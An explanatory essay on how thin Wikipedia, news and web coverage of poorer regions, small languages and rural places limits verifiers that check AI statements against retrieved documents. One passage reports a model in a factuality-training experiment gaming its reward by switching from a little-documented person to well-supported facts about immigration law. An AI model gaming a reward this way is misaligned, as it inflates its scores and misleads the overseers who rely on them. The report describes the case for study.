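# How uneven web coverage of the world limits retrieval-based checking of AI outputs

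## How AI outputs are checked against retrieved documents

Retrieval-grounded oversight means checking AI outputs against documents retrieved for that purpose, either by hand or with software. A verifier is a program that takes a statement, searches for relevant documents and returns a verdict. Such checking is needed because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mix true and false statements in fluent answers. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination, and it is seldom recognizable from its wording. Checking by hand is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short machine-written biographies and paid about $4 for each biography, because the average one contained between 26 and 41 separate facts, depending on the model.

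The claims a verifier can check depend on its reference corpus, the body of documents it may search. Common choices are Wikipedia and the open web, searched through Google. Both contain far more about some countries, languages and subjects than about others. Coverage is the share of checkable claims about a place or topic for which the corpus holds usable evidence. A place with low coverage is under-documented in the corpus, even if its residents know a lot about it or keep extensive paper records.

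### Where the checks happen

One use of these checks is to measure how accurate models are. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's suite of factuality tests. One tests whether a long answer stays within a supplied document, another requires the model to use a search tool, and a third tests memory by asking factual questions without tools. For the memory test, the team kept only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, assuming that every model has trained on it. That is reasonable for a test of recall, but it excludes any fact missing from Wikipedia. Laboratories also count errors in live use. An OpenAI chart of ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on shows incorrect claims at 4.5% for the thinking version of GPT-5, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o.

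Developers also build the checks into training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards answers that get higher rewards. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta based much of the reward on checking each answer against Google results. To make this practical, they had to cut the checking time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. The hallucination rate then fell by 23.1 percentage points on average across six benchmarks. However, the same kind of checker graded the finished model, so the fall was in unsupported claims, which aren't necessarily false. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a stricter rule, giving a reward of one only if evidence supports all the information in the answer, and zero otherwise.

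Less is publicly known about the checks inside products. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that OpenAI counts fact-checking subsystems among its measures against hallucination. Some assistants print links beside their sentences and leave the checking to the reader. These links can mislead. In the answers that Min and colleagues collected from the search assistant Perplexity in 2023, 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones carried a citation.

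Professional fact-checkers also use automated tools, with some reservations. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers on five continents. The interviewees were fairly happy to let software monitor social media or pull passages out of long files. For evidence, they wanted primary sources such as court documents and official statements, but automated systems mostly draw on news articles and Wikipedia.

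### From a sentence to a score

For example, a user might ask an assistant about health care in Tolmeru, a made-up district town, and get an answer that includes the sentence "The Tolmeru clinic serves most of the district, and it opened a maternity ward in 2019." In this example, both halves of the sentence are true.

The verifier first uses a language model to split the text into atomic claims, single statements that it can check separately. Here the model should produce "The Tolmeru clinic serves most of the district" and "The Tolmeru clinic opened a maternity ward in 2019". The clinic's name needs to replace "it" in the second claim because a search for "it opened a maternity ward in 2019" would not return anything useful.

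Next, the verifier searches for evidence on the claim about the ward. Some verifiers send the claim to the search engine word for word, while others have a language model write several queries. The engine returns a ranked list, and the verifier keeps the top few results. Search engines rank by relevance, which Warren and colleagues point out is a poor measure of how useful a page is for deciding whether a claim is true. For Tolmeru, the list might hold a ministry page about maternal care nationwide, a hotel listing, and a news item about a new ward in a larger town with a similar name.

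A language model then compares the claim with these passages and returns one of three verdicts: "supported" if the passages confirm every part of the claim, "refuted" if they contradict at least one part, and "insufficient" if they do neither. No result mentions the Tolmeru ward, so the right verdict is "insufficient". A weak model might still confuse the two towns and return "refuted", because the other ward opened in 2014.

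Last, the verifier combines its verdicts into a score. The simplest score for an answer is the fraction of its claims that are supported, and a model's score is the average over its answers.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

For FActScore, Min and colleagues chose 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, asked three AI systems to write a biography of each, and had annotators check every atomic fact against English Wikipedia. The annotators set aside irrelevant facts and labeled the rest "Supported" if Wikipedia backed them, or "Not-supported" if Wikipedia either contradicted them or had no evidence on them. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

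The team also automated the check. For each of the three systems, the best automated variant came within two percentage points of the human score. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and the automated judges were less reliable on single facts. When ChatGPT served as judge, most of its mistakes were accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support.

SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) also splits an answer into claims, but checks them using Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each claim so that the claim makes sense alone, checks that it is relevant to the question, and then searches. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls to a language model or search engine to check one claim this way: two to prepare the claim, five to write queries, five to run them and one for the verdict.

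Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, noted that FActScore and SAFE extract everything in a text, including opinions and personal anecdotes that no document could confirm or refute. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It searches Google for each claim unchanged and takes the title, snippet and link of up to ten results, without opening the pages. Human annotators found that the top result helped to confirm or contradict a claim 35.6% of the time, and the last result 13.3%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge.

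If answers were scored only by the share of their claims that are supported, a model could score well by writing very little, so VeriScore follows SAFE in combining precision and recall. Precision P is the number of supported claims S divided by the total number of claims. Recall R is S divided by K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims that models produce for questions in that domain. The score for one answer is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the answer about Tolmeru holds ten claims, the verifier finds support for six, and K is 8. Then P is 0.60, R is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. If a single web page had confirmed the claim about the maternity ward, S would be 7 and the same answer would score 0.78.

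Chen and colleagues also use this kind of score in training. Their reward runs on a faster version of VeriScore, and its first term is F / (T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A true claim for which Google shows no support raises T but not F, so it lowers this term. In their early experiments, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could offer more on immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This is only one anecdote, but it shows a model earning a high factual score by switching from a person it gave little information about to a subject with plenty of support. The team added a term for quality and relevance to stop this.

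The agentic verifiers of 2026 replace the fixed sequence with a trained model that chooses its next step. EAVer groups related claims and searches only for groups that include a low-confidence claim, averaging about three searches per answer. It judges high-confidence claims without documents. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that can search, open a page or stop, using up to 30 calls, and that has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence.

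### Support and truth

Grounding ties a statement to a source that supports it, so a grounded statement is false if its source is wrong. Min and colleagues acknowledge this. They define their score relative to a source that readers trust, and they assume that the source does not contradict itself. Wikipedia was mostly consistent in their biographies, but its article on the Indian film producer Sajid Nadiadwala contradicted itself. One sentence credited the film *Kick* with various awards for a debut director, while a table correctly listed only one. The sentence cited a news article that did not support it, and Perplexity repeated the sentence.

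The harder the subject, the weaker the evidence a supporting source gives that a claim is true. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies long research reports written by AI and warns that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Checking a claim against the wider literature is hard even for specialists. The team gave PhD-level experts claims to check in their own fields and hid some with known answers among them. Working unaided, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

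An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against Google results, which supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Because contradictions were so rare, the team merged them with the inconclusive cases under a single "unsupported" label. For 94% of the claims under that label in this sample, annotators had found no contradicting evidence strong enough for a verdict. Some of these claims were surely hallucinations, but, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, the label does not show which.

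Min and colleagues tried to find out how often facts are unfairly labelled unsupported. They searched the whole web for 30 facts about rarely mentioned people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention. Ten percent is a modest rate, but the sample is tiny, and everyone in it had a Wikipedia page, which a district clinic may well not have.

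In newer work, Wang and colleagues state the limit more carefully by defining "not enough information" as a verdict on the retrieved evidence, which does not imply that the claim is false. For a related reason, they dropped the test claims labeled "no information" in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. That label means that SciFact's own 5,183 abstracts neither support nor refute the claim, but the open web might do either.

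### Four ways evidence can be missing

Suppose again that the Tolmeru ward did open in 2019. Perhaps the midwives and their patients remember the year, but nobody ever recorded it.

Sometimes a record exists only offline, in a clinic's register or the minutes of a district council. Human fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues contact officials or academics when they cannot find what they need, and one Ukrainian journalist described asking environmental experts whether a figure was realistic. Warren and colleagues note that an automated system must first recognise that the evidence is missing.

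The verifier can also miss evidence that is online. The evidence may lie outside the reference corpus, as Wardere's memoir did. It may rank eleventh when the verifier keeps ten results, or appear far down a page when the verifier receives only a snippet. A scanned notice, or one in a language the system handles badly, does not help either. Even sensible precautions can exclude a useful page. To keep out pages newer than the claim, the search tool in the tests of OpenFC discards every result whose publication date it cannot establish, which would include an undated announcement on the council's website.

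In all these situations, the language model that gives the verdict receives only a handful of passages that do not mention the ward. It returns "insufficient", or "unsupported" where the method has two labels, whether the record never existed, exists but is not online, or could be found with a better query.

The remaining possibility is a page that is online, easy to find and wrong. Say a directory of clinics wrongly gives 2016 as the year the ward opened. The verifier marks the assistant's true claim as refuted because the directory directly contradicts it, which is a false alarm. Had the assistant copied 2016 from the same directory, the verifier would have marked the date as supported and linked to the directory, resulting in a missed error.

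## Which places Wikipedia covers

A verifier that searches only Wikipedia can confirm the claim about Tolmeru's maternity ward only if a volunteer editor has written about the ward there. Researchers can't list and look up every checkable claim about a country, so they count articles, words or database entries instead. The gaps in coverage look different depending on which of these they count.

### Articles on a map

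Many Wikipedia articles carry a geotag, the coordinates of the town, building or battle they describe. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* maps these articles in 44 language editions as of November 2012. The institute left out articles with more than four geotags, which were mostly lists, and gave each remaining article a single location. Slightly more than half of the 3,336,473 articles it counted were about places, people and events inside a circle over Europe that holds about 2.5% of the world's land.

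In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Geotagging reveals Wikipedia is not quite so equal after all* (2014), Antarctica had 14,959 articles, more than any country in Africa. Japan had just over 94,000, more than the 88,342 for the entire Middle East and North Africa. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Information Imbalance*, using data from February 2013, gives South Africa about 8,500 articles and Rwanda, Burundi and Sierra Leone fewer than 600 each. Africa had 2.6% of the articles but 14% of the world's people and 20% of its land.

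These counts include a village ten times if it has articles in ten languages, though the tenth article may add nothing that a verifier could use. Land area is a poor basis for comparison because there is little to write about in an empty desert. Counting articles per person is fairer to crowded countries but still shows a wide gap. In 2018 the Oxford Internet Institute reported that Africa had 15% as many articles as Europe and almost twice the population, which works out to less than a tenth as many articles per person.

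Articles inside the European circle were shorter, with a median of 215 words compared with 260 outside it, so Europe's advantage lay in the number of articles. Some languages need more words than others to say the same thing, which may explain part of the difference. An article this short might give a town's population and its river, but it has little room for details such as its clinic.

A more direct method is to take an outside list and check how much of it Wikipedia covers. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) cites a comparison with the Global Terrorism Database for 2015, in which Wikipedia covered about 78% of the attacks in Western countries and 28% of those elsewhere. This comes closest to measuring how often a verifier would find an event in Wikipedia, but only for one dramatic kind of event. The database also relies on press reports, so attacks that no newspaper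 reported are missing from both it and Wikipedia, and the true figure outside the West is probably below 28%.

### What has changed since 2012

Wikipedia has grown a great deal since the first Oxford maps. Dittus and Graham (2019), in *Wikipedia's Global Geography*, found more than 7 million geotags across 300 languages in data from early 2018. That was ten times as many as on their earlier map, which covered only English. They attributed the increase partly to the added languages and partly to real growth in coverage of the rest of the world. By then the Oxford researchers were describing Antarctica as better covered than most African countries, whereas in 2014 it had been better covered than all of them.

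By December 2025, Wikipedia had over 66 million articles in 342 languages, according to the Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*. That total covers every subject and doesn't show where the growth happened.

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) counts facts by region. The facts came from Wikidata, a companion database to Wikipedia that stores facts as short statements, such as a person's birthplace. Using a snapshot from 1 November 2025, the researchers' software searched each subject's Wikipedia pages for passages that matched its statements. Europe accounted for 34.2% of the matched facts about subjects with coordinates, North America for 18.1%, East Asia for 17.0% and South Asia for 8.0%. Sub-Saharan Africa, home to roughly 15% of the world's people, accounted for 5.0%.

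Europe and North America therefore account for about 52% of these facts, whereas the Oxford institute put their share of geotagged articles at 84% in 2014. Some of the difference may be real progress, but the two figures can't be read as a trend. FactNet counts each fact once, however many languages repeat it, and that alone would shrink Europe's lead.

The figures for people are also lopsided. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analysed Wikidata's entries on 6.5 million people as they stood in August 2026. Western Europe and North America, with 14% of the world's population, account for about 53% of the citizenship statements. Only 38% of the entries state a citizenship, and Kronk's tests indicate that the omissions are not random, so the two regions' share of all 6.5 million people could be higher or lower.

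Even if an encyclopedia's readers mostly want to know about a few countries, that may not fully justify its uneven coverage. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, cites one study that found a larger gap between the citizens of richer and poorer countries than users' information needs would suggest. Popularity is also a weak excuse for gaps in a source used for checking, because a user who asks about Tolmeru needs a correct answer even if nobody else asks that year.

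### Why some countries have so few articles

*Uneven Geographies of User-Generated Information* (Graham, Hogan and colleagues, 2014) presents a statistical model of how Wikipedia coverage differs between countries. Three factors account for much of the variation: a country's population, its broadband access, and the number of Wikipedia edits made from it (Graham, 2014, *Why global contributions to Wikipedia are so unequal*). Countries with more people have more events and places to write about, and broadband makes writing about them easier. The Oxford Internet Institute describes poor broadband access as a stronger barrier than population, education or GDP.

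The third factor explains less than it seems to. Editors often write about their home country, so a country whose residents make many edits will tend to have many articles about it, almost by definition. The countries where the model predicts article counts poorly are more informative.

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are rich and well connected but had far fewer articles than the model predicted, as did most of the Middle East and North Africa. Sudan, Uganda, Malawi, Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia also had far fewer than predicted. Graham and colleagues concluded that better connectivity is necessary but not sufficient for good coverage. Mali, Chad, Niger and Burkina Faso had at least as many articles as predicted, although some countries in this group still had very few. Graham's team guessed that outsiders had written articles about these countries for the sake of completeness. Britain,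 Sweden, Japan and Germany were extensively covered even after the adjustments, which Graham links to strong habits of collecting and curating information in local languages.

Outsiders write much of the coverage elsewhere too. In a press release about Graham's research, the University of Oxford (2015) reported that nearly half of all edits to articles about places came from Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Italy, and that the Netherlands had more editors than all of Africa. The imbalance remained a decade later. In *African science and tech 'missing' from Wikipedia* (2025), Anusha Alikhan of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, puts Africa's share of editors at 2%.

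Editors who live in poorer regions often write about richer ones, a pull that Graham, Straumann and Hogan (2015) call "informational magnetism" in *Digital Divisions of Labor and Informational Magnetism*. The Middle East and North Africa fit this pattern well. The Oxford Internet Institute (2015) found that fewer than half of the region's edits concerned the region itself, and that a substantial share went to North America. In Sub-Saharan Africa, however, editors devoted almost the same proportion of their work to their own region as editors in Europe and North America devoted to theirs, according to the Institute's *Explaining locally-contributed content in Wikipedia about Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014). But they were so few that even a modest number of edits from abroad outweighed theirs.

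Wikipedia's sourcing rules also limit what it covers, and having more editors would not change that. Editors must be able to support what they write with published material, and a subject normally needs coverage in independent sources before it gets its own article. These rules keep out a lot of invention and self-promotion, but they also mean that a Tolmeru midwife who remembers the ward opening cannot add the date unless she has a published source to cite, such as a newspaper story or a ministry report.

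The rule therefore carries gaps in the press and in publishing into the encyclopedia. Graham points out that any article needs a base of books, maps and other material, and that editors find it easier to extend existing pages than to start new ones. In *Not at Home on the Range*, Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2019) cite research by Sen and colleagues, who found that articles about places in poorer countries, and in countries with weaker publishing industries, had fewer local editors and cited fewer local sources. This correlation fits the account above, but it cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effects of poverty. Still, if a local newspaper never covered the clinic, a verifier is unlikely to find information about it on Wikipedia either.

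### The gap between languages

Shen and colleagues sorted 316 Wikipedia editions by size and counted the evidence passages in each group. A fact that appears in several languages has several passages, so the shares are of text that could support a claim, not of distinct facts. The last column gives the proportion of facts for which the software found a passage, counting only facts whose subject had a page in that language.

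| Articles in the edition | Languages | Share of passages | Facts matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 or more | 71 | 84.3% | 79% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 94 | 12.8% | 58% |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 151 | 2.9% | 36% |

Nearly half of the languages share 2.9% of the passages. The last column is equally important because it shows that having a page is not enough. Many pages in the smallest editions are stubs, with a sentence or two and no table of basic facts. Some of the shortfall comes from the matching software, which misses an estimated 17% of matches in the largest editions and 36% in the smallest. Even allowing for that, a verifier working in a small language will often open the right page and find nothing about the claim.

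The number of articles in an edition is a poor guide to how much it contains. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest Wikipedia, with 6.1 million articles at the start of 2025. The Pew Research Center traces this to Lsjbot, a program that the linguist Sverker Johansson wrote to generate articles in Cebuano and Swedish. The Cebuano edition has relatively few active users, and volunteers wrote little of it, but its article count places it among FactNet's 71 large editions. Some small editions also contain machine-translated articles, which add pages but not necessarily reliable evidence.

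Even a widely spoken language may have few Wikipedia articles about the countries where it is spoken. In the Oxford data from the early 2010s, Arabic Wikipedia had 433 geotagged articles about Egypt and 2,428 about Italy. Almost every Arabic-speaking country in the Middle East had more articles in English than in Arabic. English was also the main language for articles about much of Africa, whereas most articles about the Czech Republic were in Czech. A verifier that searches only in the language of the claim may therefore do worst in places where most of the available text is in English. Searching in English would not solve the shortage, because of more than 928,000 geotagged English articles, only 3.23% were about Africa and 1.67% about the Middle East and North Africa.

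Wikidata also has uneven language coverage in the short descriptions that tell one entry from another, such as a line identifying a person as a Kenyan politician. Kronk found that 88.1% of the people in the database had a description in English, 8.4% in Hindi and 1.8% in Swahili.

### Gaps inside rich countries and between subjects

A country can have many articles and still have thin coverage outside its cities. Johnson and colleagues compared urban and rural areas in the United States and China, using 218,709 geotagged articles from English Wikipedia and 46,124 from the Chinese edition. Articles about rural areas were of lower quality in both countries, even after the team allowed for social and economic differences between areas.

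In the United States, editors who specialised in the local area had written, on average, over 37% of the text about urban places but less than 5% of the text about very rural ones. Bots and batch-editing tools filled part of the gap, producing 4.5% of the text in the median urban area and more than 23% in rural areas. Much of this text was census data in sentence form. The article on Clayton, Missouri, for instance, had a bot-written line giving the numbers of people, households and families in 2010. Such text can help check a population figure, but not a claim about who runs the school board.

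These figures are from the mid-2010s, but a rural gap also appears in Kronk's data from 2026. Of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify, 2.48% were rural, compared with a worldwide baseline of 27.4%. The true share is probably higher, because Kronk could not locate or classify the birthplaces of another 508,270 people, and small villages are more likely to lack coordinates. If all of those birthplaces were rural, the share would rise to about 24%, still below the baseline.

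Coverage also varies by subject. In FactNet, people account for 28.4% of the facts with evidence, geographic features for 21.5%, organizations for 8.1%, events for 3.8% and built structures for 3.5%. A clinic would count as an organization, its opening as an event and its building as a built structure. *Predicting Economic Development using Geolocated Wikipedia Articles* (2019), a study on estimating local wealth from nearby articles, states that a region with no articles on hospitals may well have hospitals.

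FactNet has no separate category for local government, so the topic's share is unknown. It is probably small, because Wikipedia's editors prefer independent accounts to primary records such as council minutes. A council's vote on a clinic's budget will seldom appear in Wikipedia unless a reporter covered it.

Figures for women's share of coverage differ because they count different things. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) puts articles about women at around 17% of English Wikipedia, after 20 years of steady growth. In Wikidata, which also has entries for people without an article, women are 28.71% of those with a stated gender. In FactNet, the figure is 22.1% overall and 18.8% for people with evidence in the smallest language editions.

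History explains only part of this imbalance. For centuries, few women could hold the offices that get people into encyclopedias. But *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that women and people of color are less likely to have articles than similarly notable white men. This comparison is more informative than the raw percentages because it accounts for notability.

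Oral history is the hardest kind of knowledge to include under the sourcing rule. If the story of how Tolmeru got its clinic exists only in older residents' memories, an editor has nothing to cite, even if fifty people tell it the same way. A published book of interviews would help, but someone would first have to record them and find a publisher. Wikipedia's data cannot be used to measure how much oral history is missing, because stories that nobody could cite have no entries to count.

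## Which places the news and the crawled web cover

A verifier that searches the open web can confirm a claim about Tolmeru even if Wikipedia has no article on the town, as long as a newspaper, ministry or resident has published something about it. News matters most for claims about recent events. Gaps in news coverage are easier to measure than gaps in the wider web, because researchers can compare the number of articles with a separate list of events.

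### News per conflict event

In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) compared the number of news articles with the number of recorded conflict and protest events for 22 countries, most of them at war or in political crisis, from January 2020 to February 2026. The article counts came from GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone), which automatically collects and classifies news from thousands of outlets. The event counts came from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), which records individual incidents of political violence and protest. A country's attention ratio is its average number of GDELT articles per month divided by its average number of ACLED events per month.

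Israel had the most articles per recorded event, 63.9, about 220 times as many as Myanmar, which had the fewest, 0.29. South Sudan had 1.02, Ukraine 4.21 and Iran 12.12. Ukraine drew more articles than any other country, about 1.1 million, but it also had the most recorded events, 266,664, so its ratio was in the middle. The seven least-covered countries were Myanmar, Yemen and five in Sub-Saharan Africa: the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan, the Central African Republic, Somalia and Burkina Faso. If each article covered a single event, at least 71% of the events in Myanmar had no article.

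The 224-fold figure compares the two extremes. Iran had about 42 times as many articles per event as Myanmar, and Ukraine about four times as many as South Sudan. Poland and Belarus also had many articles per event, partly because they had almost no conflict events. The ratio also counts a small protest the same as a massacre, so a country with many minor incidents can look neglected even if its worst attacks were widely covered.

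Both databases have gaps, which may skew the ratios in opposite directions. ACLED relies on news reports, aid groups and governments, so it misses more events in places that journalists can't easily reach. Adding those events would lower the lowest ratios further. According to Nemkova, GDELT mainly indexes English-language news and largely lacks reporting in Burmese, Hausa or Tigrinya, so a verifier that could read those languages might find more coverage than the ratio suggests.

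However, Kwak and An (2014), in *Understanding News Geography and Major Determinants of Global News Coverage of Disasters*, describe GDELT as tracking news in over 100 languages, which leaves its coverage outside English unclear. They also looked for the 30 worst disasters that Wikipedia listed for the first five months of 2014 and found all of them in GDELT. This is a weak test, because a news database is unlikely to miss a disaster prominent enough for Wikipedia's list.

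### Forecasts for well-covered and neglected conflicts

Nemkova then tested whether language models forecast violence differently in well-covered and neglected countries. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, two models from 2024, received only a country's name and a 30-day period, and had no search tool. They had to predict whether conflict deaths would exceed 130% of their recent level, which happened in 132 of the 660 test cases.

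Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, but it happened in only 53. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, so it missed all five that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of forecasting. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did better using eleven measures of recent violence, without being given the country's identity. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.40, compared with 0.37 for Llama, 0.33 for GPT-4o, and 0.33 for predicting escalation every time.

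Adding ACLED's event counts for the previous three months to the prompt made the language models worse overall, lowering Llama's score to 0.25 and GPT-4o's to 0.17. GPT-4o improved only in the most-covered countries, where it had caught nothing without the counts. The regression had an advantage in the comparison because it also used death counts and more recent data. Still, the lower scores suggest that adding relevant figures to a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well.

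It is less clear whether thin news coverage caused the failures. A name and a date alone give a model little basis for changing its answer from month to month. Llama also predicted escalation in all 30 cases for Israel, the most heavily covered country, and in all 30 for Ukraine. This pattern looks more like a response to the countries' reputations for violence than to a shortage of news about them. Nemkova acknowledges that the study cannot establish a cause. The study also did not test models that retrieve articles, so its results may not apply to a verifier that does.

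### Which countries make the news

Eisensee and Strömberg estimated in 2007 that a disaster in Africa needed about 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to receive equal coverage on US television news. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, point out that the data cover 1968 to 2002, and that American audiences were especially interested in Eastern Europe during the Cold War. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what a search engine would find today.

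Cai and colleagues made a newer comparison using FAME, their method for matching news articles to events in disaster and terrorism databases. FAME first selects articles that appeared within a week of an event and mention the country and the type of event. GPT-3.5 then uses the headline and first three sentences to classify whether each article discusses the event. The team applied FAME to about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French from the first half of 2020, and found 27,441 articles about 188 disasters and 282 attacks.

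The median event had 13 articles in English, 1.5 in Spanish and none in French. The French collection was about a tenth the size of the English one, but a verifier that searched only the French collection would still have found nothing about at least half of these events. The most-covered events weren't always the deadliest. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines killed one person and had 2,617 articles, almost as many as Cyclone Amphan in India, where 90 people died.

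Cai and colleagues then tested which of 47 factors best predicted coverage. Deaths and the affected country's GDP were among the strongest. Trade between the affected country and the one reporting the news also predicted coverage of attacks in all three languages. In US news, a disaster in Nigeria needed 10 times as many deaths as one in Russia to get equal coverage, and a terrorist attack needed 21 times as many. After allowing for GDP and other factors, the team found no significant difference between Africa and Europe in US coverage of disasters. If wealth explains the gap, poor countries outside Africa should also get less coverage. The study's estimates are rough because it covered only six months, when the pandemic dominated the news, and the team replaced missing death tolls with an average.

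Kwak and An found a different pattern in 195,513 disasters from 2013 and 2014. News media in slightly more countries covered a disaster when it happened in a politically unstable country. But their list of disasters came from GDELT, so it could not include any that no outlet had reported. They also counted how many countries covered a disaster, whereas Cai and colleagues counted articles.

The best predictor of coverage in the model was whether Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press or Reuters had reported the disaster. This explained 18% of the variation, compared with about 3% for national traits such as population and stability. Many smaller outlets can't afford foreign correspondents and depend on agency copy, though the agencies may also choose stories that would have spread anyway. The median disaster appeared in the media of only one country. For such an event, a verifier has to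 find and read that country's press.

News coverage also depends on distance. Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026), in *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, collected 54,806 German-language articles about landslides outside Germany between 2000 and 2024. They grouped articles about the same country on nearby days into 4,567 bursts of coverage. Europe accounted for 35.9% of these bursts, but 7.6% of the landslides in EM-DAT, an international disaster database, and 8.0% of those predicted by a World Bank hazard model. Asia accounted for 31.7% of the bursts, compared with 53.1% of the landslides in the database and 57.5% of those predicted by the model.

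Coverage was similarly uneven by income. High-income countries accounted for 47.8% of the bursts but 17.0% of the EM-DAT entries, and most of the shortfall was in middle-income countries. Low-income countries had 4.5% of the bursts, compared with 8.2% in EM-DAT and 3.9% in the World Bank model. The comparison with EM-DAT probably exaggerates Europe's advantage, because EM-DAT leaves out most minor landslides, while German newspapers often report one that blocks a road in Austria. But the World Bank model has no such threshold and still gives Europe a small share, so EM-DAT's selection of events doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

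### Working out where a web page comes from

Much of the information a verifier might need never appeared in the news. For example, a clinic's own website or a ministry's list of hospitals could settle the claim about the Tolmeru ward. Researchers who study the wider web mostly use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes free archives of web pages. Each monthly archive has 2 to 3 billion addresses, according to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026). Few pages include their country of origin, so researchers infer it from the web address, the server or the text.

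The simplest clue to a website's country is a country domain, such as .ke for Kenya. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) checked 200 sites under eight countries' domains and found that the domain gave the right country for 191. But this method cannot identify the country of a .com site. It also fails when a country's domain has become popular elsewhere, as Anguilla's .ai has with technology companies.

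A server's IP address shows roughly where the server is, but a Kenyan newspaper may rent space in an American data center, and large sites keep copies in several countries. The language and region settings in a page's code are another clue to where the page comes from, though nobody checks that they are correct.

Place names in the text show what a page is about, which matters more to a verifier than where its owner lives. But these names are often vague or ambiguous. "Georgia", for example, may mean the country or the US state. Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* that only 18.7% of Common Crawl's documents contain a street address or map coordinates.

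Looser matching finds more places but can give badly wrong results. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), an audit of the captions in large image collections, Iceland was the country most often identified in one collection, possibly because of repeated content. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found a more believable general pattern, in which English captions over-represent the United States, Britain and Canada and under-represent African and South American countries, while Japan appears most often in Japanese captions. Captions are a narrow sample of web text, but they add to the evidence that searching in another language changes which countries a verifier can find text about.

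In *FineWeb-CLaR*, the largest recent audit, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) could assign a region to only 25.6% of 30.9 billion documents using clues in the web addresses. The documents came from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two collections of filtered Common Crawl pages for training language models. The English collection covers crawls up to mid-2025 and the multilingual one up to mid-2024, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

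Even their most confident labels often disagreed with other clues. In a sample of pages, the label matched the server's country for 21.9% and the region declared in the page's code for 41.4%. A mismatch isn't always an error, because the clues describe different things. An Egyptian recipe site, for example, may use a .com address and a French server. But the mismatches mean that any table of web pages by country depends heavily on the method used.

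### Web text compared with population

*Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (Dunn and Adams, 2020) used country domains to compare Common Crawl text with population. Its corpus had 16.65 billion words from crawls between 2014 and 2017. *Mapping Languages* (Dunn, 2020) enlarged the corpus to 423 billion words, extended it to June 2019 and added country domains in non-Latin scripts. The table gives each region's share of the world's population and of the words in each version of the corpus. The figures for Sub-Saharan Africa exclude four southern African countries, which are grouped separately.

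| Region | Population | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 33.6% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 15.3% |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 12.2% |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 11.6% |
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Southeast Asia | 8.4% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Middle East | 4.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 10.1% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

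In the larger version of the corpus, Western Europe had about 43 times as many words per person as Sub-Saharan Africa. That figure is uncertain because both versions leave out .com sites, which excludes most American text and an unknown amount from African businesses and newspapers. From one version to the other, the Middle East's share of the text fell by nine-tenths and Eastern Europe's nearly halved. Real changes in publishing could not explain shifts that large, so much of the difference must come from how the text was collected and cleaned. In both versions, however, South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa have a far smaller share of the text than of the world's population.

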